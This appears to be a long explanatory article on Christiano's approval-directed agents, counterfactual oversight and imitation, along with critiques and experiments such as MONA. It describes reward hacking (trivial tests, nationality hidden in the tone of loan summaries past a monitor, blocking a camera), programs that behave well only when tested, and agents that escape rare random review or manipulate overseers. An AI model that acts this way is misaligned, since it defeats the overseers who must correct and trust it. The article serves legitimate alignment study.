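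In a note on a later copy, Christiano withdrew the conclusion. He now thought developers could probably make approval-directed agents with black-box search, or with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. His priority was either to make this work or to find out exactly what prevented it. He said the systems he now had in mind were closest to the "learning from examples" case. This made the proposal much more relevant to real AI, but it also relied on the version he had been least comfortable with. The note did not include a solution to the problem of programs that behave well only in tests.

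### Predicting approval by inferring goals

Other researchers told Christiano that it would be easier to have machines learn people's goals. They argued that the simplest description of a good policy, or rule for choosing actions, is often a goal plus a model of the world. They also argued that data about what people want and what causes what is plentiful, while ratings of an AI's individual decisions are expensive, and that an approval-directed agent can never do better than its overseer's judgment. Christiano responded to these arguments in Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?*.

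Christiano replied that an agent could learn goals in order to earn approval. A person who had to win the approval of alien overseers could watch what they did, work out what they valued, and help them get it. Working out values from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. If this method works well, an approval-directed agent can use it and do roughly as well as an agent built around it. The approval-directed agent would need only a few ratings to confirm that the overseer approves of actions that lead to the results the overseer wants. To deal with the limits of human judgment, Christiano relied on letting the overseer consult another approval-directed agent.

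An approval-directed agent can treat the goal it infers as an approximation of what people want. If pursuing that goal would involve something people would object to, the agent can predict the objection and do something else. An agent built to maximise the inferred goal has no such check. But the check fails if the agent predicts objections using the same mistaken model of what people want.

### The crater

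By the time he adopted the term "act-based agents", Christiano had a broader argument for why small errors would not matter, which covered approval-directed agents, imitators and systems that infer what the user wants in the short term. In his post on these agents, hosted by Arbital, he observed that even a very vague understanding of people is enough to tell that a user would not approve of being killed. Most roughly correct models of the user would also imply that the agent should ask the user what to do and not manipulate them. He pictured the right behaviour as surrounded by a "massive crater" of behaviours that are good enough, and argued that a system starting anywhere in the crater will accept corrections and end up behaving correctly.

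Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher whom Christiano credited with the term "act-based", was not persuaded. As Christiano reported his objection, a system that learns to predict people might conclude that they take and approve of actions that maximise expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible results. That could summarise the training data well, but the system might be wrong about what people value, or about how they weigh evidence and choices. It could then kill its users because doing so was best according to its version of human values.

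Christiano was not convinced. Such a prediction would be plainly wrong, even comical to people, so the dispute was about how hard it would be for a machine to detect that it was wrong, or at least doubtful. He allowed that this might seem easy to us only because we are people predicting people, but he still thought a system could easily learn that humans don't generally endorse actions that kill them.

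This reply works well when the harmful action is easy to recognise. If the action is the first of twenty steps that each look reasonable, the system has to predict what Hugh would think if he understood where those steps led. Christiano proposed solving this by giving Hugh more time and help.

Ryan Carey, another participant in the discussion, made an objection that applies even if the system's model of people is very good. He agreed that a system might be safe if it sampled from the range of things people do, because an action close to a good one would probably be good too. But a system that searches for the best action can find unforeseen extremes. Suppose one action in a million is harmful but gets far too high a rating from the predictor. A system that samples actions at random will pick a harmful one about once in a million choices. With the same predictor, a system that takes the top-rated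 of ten million random actions will pick a harmful one almost every time.

Christiano accepted a version of this problem in *Abstract approval-direction*. If developers train the agent on people's actual ratings, it has an incentive to find actions that distort people's judgment just by being seen. The incentive applies when the agent shows a person an action to rate, not when it carries the action out, which reduces the danger but does not remove it. He noted that some safety researchers considered the problem a deal-breaker.

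He later described the crater in terms of corrigibility, as a "basin of attraction" into which slightly flawed systems would settle as people improved them. Jeremy Gillen disputes this in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He compares developers to shipbuilders who can test a new design only on a lake. They can fix every leak they find and the ship may still sink in an ocean storm, because the lake never put that much stress on the hull. Shipbuilders can at least calculate what a storm will do, but AI developers have no comparable theory of how a system will change as it learns, improves itself and takes over more research. Training away a visible fault may only teach the system to pass the test. Gillen concludes that this path is almost certain to fail, though he agrees that fixing visible problems improves the odds somewhat. He bases this estimate on reasoning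 about how hypothetical designs might fail, not on experiments. Even so, his argument shows that the crater depends on people being able to see the remaining errors, as well as on a good starting point.

### Optimising a learned model of approval

Developers now do something close to what Carey warned about. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, a second model is trained to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2023, using a fixed model in place of human judges. As the language model moved away from its starting point, the quality of its answers rose and then fell, although training still rewarded higher predicted approval.

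Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the amount of human data matters. They used a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) in place of human judges. They sampled 600 answers for each of 1,000 prompts and paired them, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. They then trained much smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, to predict which answer the large model preferred.

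In their theoretical model, the average improvement in true quality over the starting model is at most

σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

Here σ is the spread in the true quality of answers, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. K is the KL divergence the developer allows between the new model and the old one, so it measures how hard the developer optimises. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise the ceiling, though more data can raise it slowly. If p were 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by about 38%. A simplified version of the formula fitted the experiments well, with an R² of 97% to 99%.

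Under Christiano's rule, Arthur takes the top-rated action, with no limit like K. These results suggest that a practical version needs a limit, and that it should depend on how much Hugh has taught Arthur. Letting Hugh add ratings along the way also helps. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining on fresh human feedback slows the over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time. These studies are about the quality of a model's answers, so they can't show whether a powerful agent's mistakes would be catastrophic.

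Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, address that question mathematically. They identify conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes will almost always produce a catastrophe. To prevent this, its designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe. For example, a coding agent that acts at random on an electricity company's software would struggle to get a change accepted, let alone bring down the grid.

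The theorem doesn't cover objectives that judge actions directly, and Marklund and colleagues give imitation of humans as an example. This supports Christiano's decision to judge actions instead of outcomes, but it doesn't prove that approval is safe. Hugh will often rate an action by its expected results. If one "action" is a complete plan for running the grid, rating the action differs little from rating the outcome.

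### MONA

The most direct experimental test so far came from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They were interested in hacks that take several steps. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from all later steps, so an agent can learn to do something now because it will make a later reward easier to get. MONA trains each action only on

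r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent still learns to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. The paper cites Christiano's 2014 post as having a similar aim.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the first model learned to write correct but very easy tests, and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it received the same feedback and got a lower measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The researchers repeated the training ten times with each method.

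In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten version alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten version. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with concern, and the monitor did not flag this. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

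At one point the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it favoured mentions of nationality, but the results were qualitatively the same. The monitor's approval therefore had little effect in this experiment, and the short horizon accounts for most of the difference.

The third experiment took place in a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. The agent should push one box into a hole, at which point a camera sees the box and ends the episode. It can earn more by blocking the camera with a box and pushing in two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed the contrast in DeepMind's released data for neural network agents, then replaced the perfect approval signal with one learned from examples:

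| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The setup in the last row is closest to Christiano's proposal, because a real Arthur would have to learn what Hugh approves of. It also provides the weakest evidence, because Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. Longer training might make these agents useful, or might bring the cheating back.

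How the overseer decides on approval also matters. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on results. They had a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task, then scored the copy's decision. The hidden signals returned because the agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of the summary. They therefore recommend that the overseer predict whether an action will help, without observing its results. This fits Christiano's rule, in which approval depends on what Hugh thinks of an action.

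MONA does not stop an agent from cheating in a single step, such as by writing code in the programming task that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. It also does not remove the incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action. Another drawback is that the agent can miss good actions that the overseer does not recognise as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant, and an overseer who saw it as a blunder would have rejected it. MONA can still outperform a perfect imitator. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, if the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each position and training works perfectly, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still detect most reward hacking.

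### Keeping the aim without the training method

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks Christiano had a good aim but the wrong method. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes (2026) says he never believed that iterated amplification would produce very powerful AI, but he wants to keep the idea of approval-directed agents even if amplification is rejected.

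He starts from a comparison that Abram Demski made in 2018. An agent that maximises the output of a scoring program will rewrite the program to give high scores. The solution is for the agent to judge its plans by the current program, which gives a low score to rewriting it. Similarly, an agent that maximises a person's future approval will manipulate the person. If it instead judges its plans by what the person thinks now, manipulating them gets a low rating.

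Byrnes believes that human pride sometimes works like this. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's approval by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But as soon as Alex thinks of this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, which gives him a reason not to go through with it. The example suggests that a capable mind can care about someone's approval without always trying to get it by deception. People do deceive those they admire, and Byrnes claims only that imagined disapproval discourages it.

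An AI would consider far too many plans for a person to inspect, so it needs a learned substitute for Hugh, and the substitute's judgments may come to differ from his. Hugh may also not understand an advanced plan. If the AI is inventing a technology with concepts he has never heard of, his imagined opinion is not much help. A commenter added that nothing corrects an imagined opinion that has drifted away from what is good.

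Gillen's essay, published a few months earlier, describes how such an imagined overseer could fail as an agent becomes more intelligent. If the overseer stays simple, the agent can win any argument against it. If the agent consults the overseer only when the overseer seems to know more, it eventually stops consulting it. If the overseer is very detailed, the agent can learn its blind spots and do things that the real person would reject on reflection. Byrnes offers pride as something to study and says he doesn't know whether it leads to a safe design.

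## Human in the counterfactual loop: replacing most human oversight by prediction

An AI's model of its overseer can become inaccurate unless it is regularly checked against the real person. In counterfactual oversight, which Christiano proposed in 2015, the AI acts on its predictions of what the overseer would say and checks them by asking the overseer about a small random share of its decisions.

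Christiano described the idea in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* as a fourth option for supervising machines that trade assets, operate heavy equipment or fight wars. In the three usual options, the machine runs unsupervised, does what a person tells it ("human in the loop"), or acts while a person watches and can step in ("human on the loop").

### The coin

Each time the system needs feedback from Hugh, the overseer, it goes through these steps:

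1. It flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability, say 0.001%.
2. On heads, it sends Hugh the relevant context and asks for his feedback, which can arrive long after the decision.
3. On heads or tails, it predicts what feedback Hugh would eventually give if the coin came up heads.
4. It acts as if Hugh had given that feedback.

Hugh's real answers then serve as training data. Because the system sometimes asks him, the prediction is about an event that actually happens. If the predictor can't tell how the coin will land, it only has to make an ordinary conditional prediction of what Hugh will say if the coin lands heads. Christiano thought a more capable predictor might work without the coin by predicting what someone would say if they had been trained for the job, but he kept the coin to be conservative.

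A system that makes a million decisions a day would consult Hugh about ten times. At half an hour each, that is five hours of work. Reviewing every decision with the same care would take 62,500 people working eight-hour shifts. The system can also act in seconds on a prediction of what Hugh would conclude after hours of thought, so even a slow group could take his place. Christiano mentioned a whole democracy as an extreme case.

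Unlike a fixed rule, counterfactual oversight doesn't require anyone to foresee every exception. A trading program that buys whatever it expects to cost more tomorrow might buy an asset that is about to be frozen, or one that causes legal or ethical trouble. Under counterfactual oversight, the program only has to predict that Hugh would object in order to avoid these purchases.

Christiano's safety claim was that, with a strong predictor, any failure comes either from a prediction error or from something that would also have gone wrong with real oversight. This is close to true by construction, because the two systems differ only in whether the feedback is predicted or real. The claim doesn't establish how often the predictor errs or how much harm the errors do. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the work with $50,000, listed harm from wrong predictions as one of two problems to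 solve. The other was that Hugh may not understand the decisions well enough to oversee them, which even perfect predictions of his feedback wouldn't fix.

Christiano assumed that predictors would be good enough by the time AI reached broadly human level, because predicting a person's judgment never requires superhuman ability. This is reasonable for everyday reactions but less obvious for the judgments that matter most here, since even a close friend of Hugh's might not know what he would decide after three hours with an unfamiliar contract. For simple settings, Christiano proposed recording the context of some decisions, letting people deliberate about them at length, and testing whether the AI or a person deciding on the spot better predicts their conclusions. If the AI does, the case against letting it decide becomes much weaker.

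### Why consult anyone at all

A sophisticated system might need to consult Hugh only a few times. Someone who hears Hugh say "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that he would object to dropping them, without any examples of dropped boxes. Weaker systems need more direct evidence, though many similar systems can share it.

Hugh also has to stay in practice. *Humans get different counterfactuals* warns that control schemes built on events of tiny probability carry extra risks, mainly because of how people might behave if the event happened. A one-in-a-hundred event doesn't make people doubt their picture of reality. For Hugh, how often he is consulted matters, not the odds for a single decision. Ten consultations a day are routine, but with the same odds per decision, a system that made only ten decisions a day would consult him about once in 27 years. Christiano's solution was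 to have one person oversee many machines.

The coin has another advantage, which Christiano explained in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers usually collect examples, train a system and then deploy it, and the situations it encounters may differ from the examples. Under counterfactual oversight, any decision can become a training example, and whether it does is determined after the system has made it. If the system can't predict the coin, the cases that Hugh checks can't differ noticeably from the cases he doesn't, so a system that behaves well on the first must also behave well on the second. This made Christiano much more optimistic about controlling AI with supervised learning. It is also relevant to a problem from his 2014 post, programs that behave well only in tests, because a program under counterfactual oversight can't tell which decisions are tests.

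But the guarantee is about averages. If each decision has a 0.001% chance of being sent to Hugh, a given kind of mistake will happen 100,000 times, on average, before he is asked about one. For a mistake that happens once a day, that takes about 274 years. A program waiting for one decisive opportunity would have a 99.999% chance of escaping review, and in the remaining cases it would already have acted by the time Hugh answered.

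Developers could instead ask Hugh about the cases they expect to learn most from, a standard technique called active learning, which should find rare mistakes sooner. Arbital's *Efficient feedback* lists it as one remedy for the cost of human feedback, which Christiano called an especially important challenge for counterfactual oversight. However, the guarantee no longer holds if the system can work out which cases Hugh will be asked about, so a careful developer would also check some cases purely at random.

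The coin also gives a system no reason to accept oversight. Christiano acknowledged that a flexible system that aimed to bypass Hugh would have many opportunities to do so, with or without a predictor. He considered the predictor a minor addition to the many things that could already fail, such as the communication channel or Hugh's understanding of the situation.

### Pseudo-genies

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the design in December 2015 in the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*. The page is about "genies", AI systems that carry out a series of human orders, each with a limited scope. Yudkowsky thought a genie might be much easier to build safely than an AI that decides for itself what is good in the long run. Christiano replied that anyone with a safe genie could turn it into a "pseudo-genie". Wherever the genie would consult a person, the pseudo-genie consults one with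 small probability, predicts the response, and behaves as if it had received the predicted response.

Christiano wanted to reduce the human effort that oversight requires. A genie needs a person to make every medium-term or long-term decision. If making those decisions well means consulting other AI systems, which need human decisions of their own, the human effort can grow exponentially.

He made two claims:

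- **Weak claim:** the pseudo-genie has no catastrophic failures unless it makes an inaccurate prediction or the real genie also fails catastrophically.
- **Strong claim:** if the person behaves sensibly, the pseudo-genie has no catastrophic failures unless it makes a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong, or the real genie also fails catastrophically.

The strong claim matters more in practice because every predictor is sometimes inaccurate. Christiano's case allowed for errors. As in his argument about the crater, he expected most of them to be harmless and even a rough model of the user to rule out fatal orders. He thought it would be more than enough to predict people as well as they predict each other. He set aside one difficulty. The AI might believe it was in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence was about to replace the person it was predicting, and might then make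 predictions that look absurd to everyone else.

Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the weak claim, with some conditions. One was that people must not answer a question differently because they missed the previous 99, which the pseudo-genie had answered for them. His main doubt was about accuracy, since he expected that most genies worth building would be unable to predict people reliably at the most critical moments. In his example, a cautious genie could make a burrito with few side effects, and report any large ones, without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. Christiano doubted that limiting side effects was easier than predicting people, because he didn't think a machine could avoid harm without predicting what its user would count as harm.

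### Ten barrels

Yudkowsky objected to the strong claim with an example of ten barrels that a person can look into but the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth contains white balls, but the AI predicts "red", and the person is appalled. The mistake is obvious to the person, but "red" was the sensible prediction given what the AI had seen. The barrels stand for questions of value or philosophy whose answers don't follow from a person's earlier answers.

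Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, puts the chance of a tenth "red" after nine in a row at 10/11, or 91%. A predictor that uses this rule should therefore report a 9% chance of being wrong, which is a good reason to ask. Earlier in the exchange, Christiano had suggested something similar, a classifier that flags any instruction with a 1% chance of drawing a vigorous objection. It would flag the tenth barrel. But after 999 red barrels the rule gives only a 0.1% chance of another colour, so the classifier would not flag the next one. The classifier works when the data show that the answer is in doubt, but Yudkowsky was worried about cases where they don't.

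He therefore wanted "good enough prediction" to mean "really actually accurate", rather than just reasonable given the data so far. The developers can't show that a predictor meets that standard just by checking that it draws sound conclusions from its examples.

### The missing warning

In Yudkowsky's other example, prediction can fail even without a surprise. Suppose a person would say something important in at least one of every 100 rounds of orders. It is reasonable to predict silence in any single round, but a system that does so in all 100 never receives the important message, which is catastrophic.

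Suppose Hugh gives a warning exactly once in every run of 100 rounds, and is equally likely to give it in any round. One predictor always outputs Hugh's most likely reply. Another samples, giving the warning with a 1% chance in each round regardless of earlier rounds. A third also samples, but takes earlier rounds in the run into account.

| | No warning | One warning | More than one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
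| Hugh | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Likeliest reply | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Independent sampling at 1% | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| Sampling that tracks the run | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The predictor that always gives the most likely reply is right in 99% of rounds but never gives the warning. The predictor that samples each round independently has the right probability for each round taken alone, but it gives the warning at least once in only 63% of runs. To match Hugh, a predictor has to keep raising the probability of the warning until it comes, from 1% in round 1 to 2% in round 51, 50% in round 99 and 100% in round 100.

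Yudkowsky expected Christiano to answer that staying silent in round 100 would then be a bad prediction error. That answer is correct, and the strong claim still holds, but only if "obviously wrong" is judged over the whole run. Yudkowsky also described a harder version with no last round, in which things slowly get worse over a million rounds and no single silence is clearly the mistake.

Counterfactual oversight makes this error easy to learn. If Hugh sees one random round without its history, he can't know that nobody has given the warning. He might well give it 1% of the time, and the independent sampler would then perfectly predict the person the system consults. The system therefore has to include the run so far in the context it sends him.

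Even then, the informative consultations are rare. A million decisions a day make 10,000 runs of 100 rounds. With independent sampling, 37% of runs reach round 100 without a warning, so the coin flip would lead to a consultation at one of these moments about once every 27 days. By then, about 99,000 runs would have ended without a warning.

### Accuracy over a whole run

These examples suggest scoring a predictor on complete runs. When the expert is a person or program that always makes the same choice in the same situation, *Learning When to Stop* (2026) scores an imitator by the probability that it departs from the expert at any point in the run. Hugh's choices are partly random, so a predictor can't be expected to match them exactly, and the score has to compare the probabilities of whole runs under Hugh and under the predictor.

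The KL divergence extends naturally to this case. As Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, explain, the divergence for a run of H rounds is exactly the sum of the divergences for each round, given the history:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ E[ D(Pₕ ‖ Qₕ) ], with the sum running over rounds h = 1 to H.

Here Pₕ and Qₕ are the person's and the model's probabilities for round h, and E averages over the histories that the person's behaviour produces. For Hugh and the independent sampler, the sum is about 1, or 0.01 per round. This per-round mismatch is roughly a twentieth of that for the bookkeeper whose 20% habit the model put at 50%, yet the sampler still omits the warning in more than a third of runs. To get the same accuracy over a run ten times as long, a developer has to make the average mismatch per round ten times smaller.

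The loss can grow faster than the number of errors. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the basic argument. Suppose a learner errs with probability ε in each of H rounds and cannot recover after its first error. If that error comes in round t, the learner loses that round and all later ones, H − t + 1 in total. For small ε, the expected loss is about εH²/2. With an error rate of 0.01%, the learner loses half a round on average in a run of 100 rounds, and about 48 in a run of 1,000.

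*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that a model can often learn to copy a person from recorded examples without needing much more data for longer runs. Researchers had long thought that the data needed grew with the square of the run's length. When the model is trained in the usual way, to maximize the probability of the person's actual answer, the data needed doesn't have to grow with length, provided that the total reward for a run has a fixed range and the model can learn a single rule for all rounds. It still grows with the square of the length if every round adds to the reward and each round needs its own rule. It can also grow that fast when the person's choices are partly random, which is closer to Hugh's case.

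All this assumes that the examples are worth copying, but Hugh will sometimes be tired or careless, and the system should ideally predict him at his best. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied an expert who makes a random slip with probability η in each of H rounds. To match the expert without the slips, a learner that has only recorded runs needs a number of runs that grows roughly as (1 − η)^(−H). With a 5% slip rate, that factor is about 170 for 100 rounds and 28,500 for 200. If the learner can instead ask what the expert would do in situations the learner has reached, the requirement grows at most as H². Asking the expert also worked better when they trained models to add 31 numbers with an expert that was wrong a fifth of the time.

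Under counterfactual oversight, Hugh gets this kind of question because the coin picks from the system's own decisions. But in the theorem of Sriraman and colleagues, the learner can ask in every round of a run, whereas Hugh answers only one question in 100,000.

How much a remaining error matters depends on whether Hugh could correct it. Foster and colleagues measure this with a recoverability parameter, which is the most harm a single wrong action can do if the expert makes every decision after it. A badly made burrito does little harm, but an order that kills the user or hands control to somebody else forfeits everything that would have followed. Yudkowsky thought powerful AI was mostly like the second case, and compared it to a space shuttle that the wrong temperature on one O-ring can destroy. He suspected that Christiano did not share his sense that enough minor-seeming flaws add up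 to "automatic death". Christiano agreed that they differed about the odds of disaster, but attributed this to other questions, such as how competently humanity would respond and how fast AI would improve.

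## Direct imitation: the copycat agent and Christiano's case against it

In counterfactual oversight, the AI predicts the overseer's feedback and then has to work out what to do with it. A copycat agent skips that second step by predicting what its user would do in the situation and doing that. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano wrote that the idea was more sensible than it first appeared, but "ultimately seriously flawed".

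The copycat's main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't make an elaborate plan to take over the world unless its user would in its place. Christiano liked how simple and robust this guarantee was. But it assumes an exact copy, and his objections to the copycat concern machines that can't copy their user exactly.

### The easy objections

People don't have wheels or grippers, so it isn't obvious what a person would do "in the AI's situation". Christiano's answer was to let the user operate the machine by remote control, so the user's outputs have the same format as the machine's.

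The user may also know things that the machine's sensors don't pick up. Christiano thought this could be handled as part of the prediction problem, because the machine can predict the user's behaviour from whatever its sensors show. But the actions can be useless even when the predictions are as accurate as possible. Suppose a driver pulls over whenever she hears a siren, about once in 500 minutes, and the car has no microphone. The car's best prediction is a 0.2% chance that she will pull over in any given minute. If it acts by sampling from its predictions, it pulls over as often as she does, but at random times, whether or not there is a siren.

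People are also bad at some of the tasks they want machines to do. Robots already made movements that a person steering them by hand would find very difficult, and Christiano expected this gap to grow. He suggested copying a person who has AI help. One AI handles the basic motions, the person combines them to do a complex task, and a second AI learns to imitate the person and the first AI working together. He later built iterated amplification on this idea.

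The last easy objection is that predicting a person is a roundabout way to solve the problem that person is solving. Christiano replied that a predictor can use ordinary AI methods. For example, it can run a planning algorithm to predict which plan someone will follow. Whether an imitator that contains a planner stays harmless became a separate dispute.

### Stacking blocks

Christiano's serious objection is that people and machines have different abilities. A machine that outperforms people in many ways may still not match them in others, so he expected that most realistic systems would be unable to imitate people exactly in any rich domain. Their designers would then have to specify which inexact copy is best.

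In Christiano's example, a person trains a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. If we treat the two kinds of failure as identical, the robot's only choice is how often to fail.

If the robot fails with probability q, then on any trial it does the same thing as the person only if both fail, which has probability 0.05 × q. This probability is highest, at 5%, when the robot always fails.

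The KL divergence gives a similar answer. D(Q ‖ P) is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person never does. If the robot always fails, D(Q ‖ P) is log(1/0.05), or about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). D(P ‖ Q), which ordinary training lowers, is infinite whatever the robot does, because the person usually stacks fast and the robot never can. Designers could make it finite by giving fast stacking a tiny fixed probability in the model. Always failing would then score best on this measure too, because the person's record contains failures but no slow stacks.

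Finally, suppose a judge watches one trial, which is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's, and guesses whose it was. If the robot never fails, a good judge is always right. If the robot always fails, the judge should guess "robot" after every failure, and is wrong only when the person fails, which happens in 2.5% of all trials.

| Robot's behaviour | Same as the person | D(Q ‖ P) | D(P ‖ Q) | Judge is right |
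|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | infinite | infinite | 100% |
| Stacks slowly 95%, fails 5% | 0.25% | infinite | infinite | 97.5% |
| Always fails | 5% | 3.0 nats | infinite | 97.5% |

Christiano wrote that always failing would make the robot hardest to distinguish from the person. If the judge only answers "person" or "robot", always failing ties with every other failure rate of 5% or more. The tie breaks if the judge instead reports a probability and is penalized by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. The best judge's average penalty is then about 0.10 nats when the robot always fails and 0.035 when it fails 5% of the time, so the robot that always fails is harder to tell apart from the person.

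The designers want a slow, successful stack. The person never produces one, so the copycat's promise rules out the one useful thing the robot can do. A robot that always fails keeps the promise, because the person sometimes fails. In this example the failures waste some time. But suppose a surgeon has to abandon one operation in twenty after the first incision, and a robot can match her only up to that point. By the same measures, the robot's best imitation of her is to abandon every operation.

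Christiano concluded that there is no guarantee an imitator will do only what its user would do, and that we should not want such a guarantee. The imitator cannot meet its objective, so its behavior depends on how it approximates that objective.

A measure of closeness that penalizes some differences less than others would fix the block example. Suppose the designers set a penalty of 0.1 for replacing a fast stack with a slow one and 1 for replacing any stack with a failure. Always failing then has an expected penalty of 0.95, while stacking slowly 95% of the time has a penalty of 0.095, the lowest possible. This works because the designers have decided that speed matters little and a standing tower matters a lot. Setting such penalties is much harder for written answers to questions, and Christiano saw no easy and principled solution.

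Christiano thought the sensible fallback was maximisation, which he called the only response that researchers really understood. The machine could infer the person's goal and pursue it, or maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. But both options bring back the problems of searching for actions that score highly, so he also thought it worth trying to repair imitation.

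### Meeting halfway

Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes fixing this problem by having the person perform the task in a way the machine can copy. Christiano thought approval suited weak systems, because they are unlikely to fool the user, and imitation suited very strong ones, because they can copy the user successfully. Real systems would probably be strong in some respects and weak in others, so they might be able to manipulate a person they could not imitate.

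The proposal is a game with three players, which they repeat until they stop improving:

- Hugh, the overseer, always performs the task. Within that limit, he tries to make Eva think he is Arthur.
- Arthur, the AI, knows nothing about the task. He tries to make Eva think he is Hugh.
- Eva, a second AI, looks at what each of them did and guesses which was which.

The task needs no formal definition, but Eva must be able to learn to tell success from failure. If Eva can't tell the players apart when the game ends, Arthur must be succeeding, because Hugh always succeeds and Eva would notice if Arthur didn't. In the block-stacking example, Eva first learns that fast stacks are Hugh's. Hugh responds by slowing down to ten seconds. Arthur can't pass for Hugh by failing, because Hugh no longer fails, so his best option is to stack the blocks slowly.

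The game can also end with Hugh unable to do the task while looking like Arthur, and Arthur unable to look like Hugh. Eva has then found a rule that sorts the ways of doing the task into those she attributes to Hugh, none of which Arthur can learn, and those she attributes to Arthur, none of which Hugh can learn. Christiano says that if no such rule exists, the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur can do the task, and the game can teach it to Arthur.

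The intersection of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities can be much weaker than either's alone. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the copycat agent can't move at all. Christiano planned to make up the lost ability by bootstrapping, but he was less certain this would work than he was for approval-directed agents.

He saw two safety advantages. First, only Hugh optimises for results in the outside world, when he decides how to do the task. Second, if Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, she can take it as a sign that Arthur chose it, so Arthur has a reason to avoid such actions. The second advantage is limited because Arthur is searching for whatever Eva mistakes for Hugh's work. If there are harmful actions she can't tell apart from Hugh's, the search may find them, just as a search for high predicted approval finds the predictor's errors.

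Hugh also has to understand Eva well enough to know what would fool her. Christiano suggested making Eva's model transparent, training her to explain her judgments, or giving Hugh detailed feedback so that he could learn by trial and error. Hugh might need AI assistants for this as well.

Playing the game for every decision would take a lot of work, so Christiano combined it with counterfactual oversight. Arthur normally just acts. Occasionally, at random or when another system suspects a mistake, the process pauses before Arthur's action takes effect. Hugh studies the situation without seeing that action, questions Eva about how she will judge, and chooses an action of his own. Eva then sees both actions and guesses which is Arthur's. If she is right, she gets 1 and Arthur gets −1. If she is wrong, the payoffs are reversed. Arthur always picks the action that would do best if the game took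 place. Hugh's feedback in the previous design can arrive long after the decision, but here he steps in early enough to prevent harm in the cases he reviews.

### Adversarial networks and apprenticeship learning

Christiano based the game on generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and others had recently introduced. In these networks, a generator learns to produce data, such as pictures, while a discriminator learns to tell its output from real examples. Arthur is the generator and Eva is the discriminator. Hugh takes the place of the real examples, and he is the new element because, unlike a photograph, he can make himself easier to imitate. Experience with these networks had shown that the generator and the discriminator need to stay roughly equal in strength, and Christiano expected his game to have the same difficulty.

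An older method is even closer. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted machines to learn tasks such as highway driving, for which people find it hard to write down a reward. A driver trades off distance from other cars, speed, choice of lane and much else, and even a competent driver can't say exactly how much each one counts. Abbeel and Ng described each state s by a list of features φ(s) and assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, w · φ(s), with unknown weights w. For a policy π, they computed the average feature totals

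μ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ], with the sum running over time steps t,

where γ, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less. The total reward of the policy is then w · μ(π). If the machine's feature totals are close to the expert's, it earns nearly as much as the expert, whatever the weights are. The algorithm brings them together as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy.
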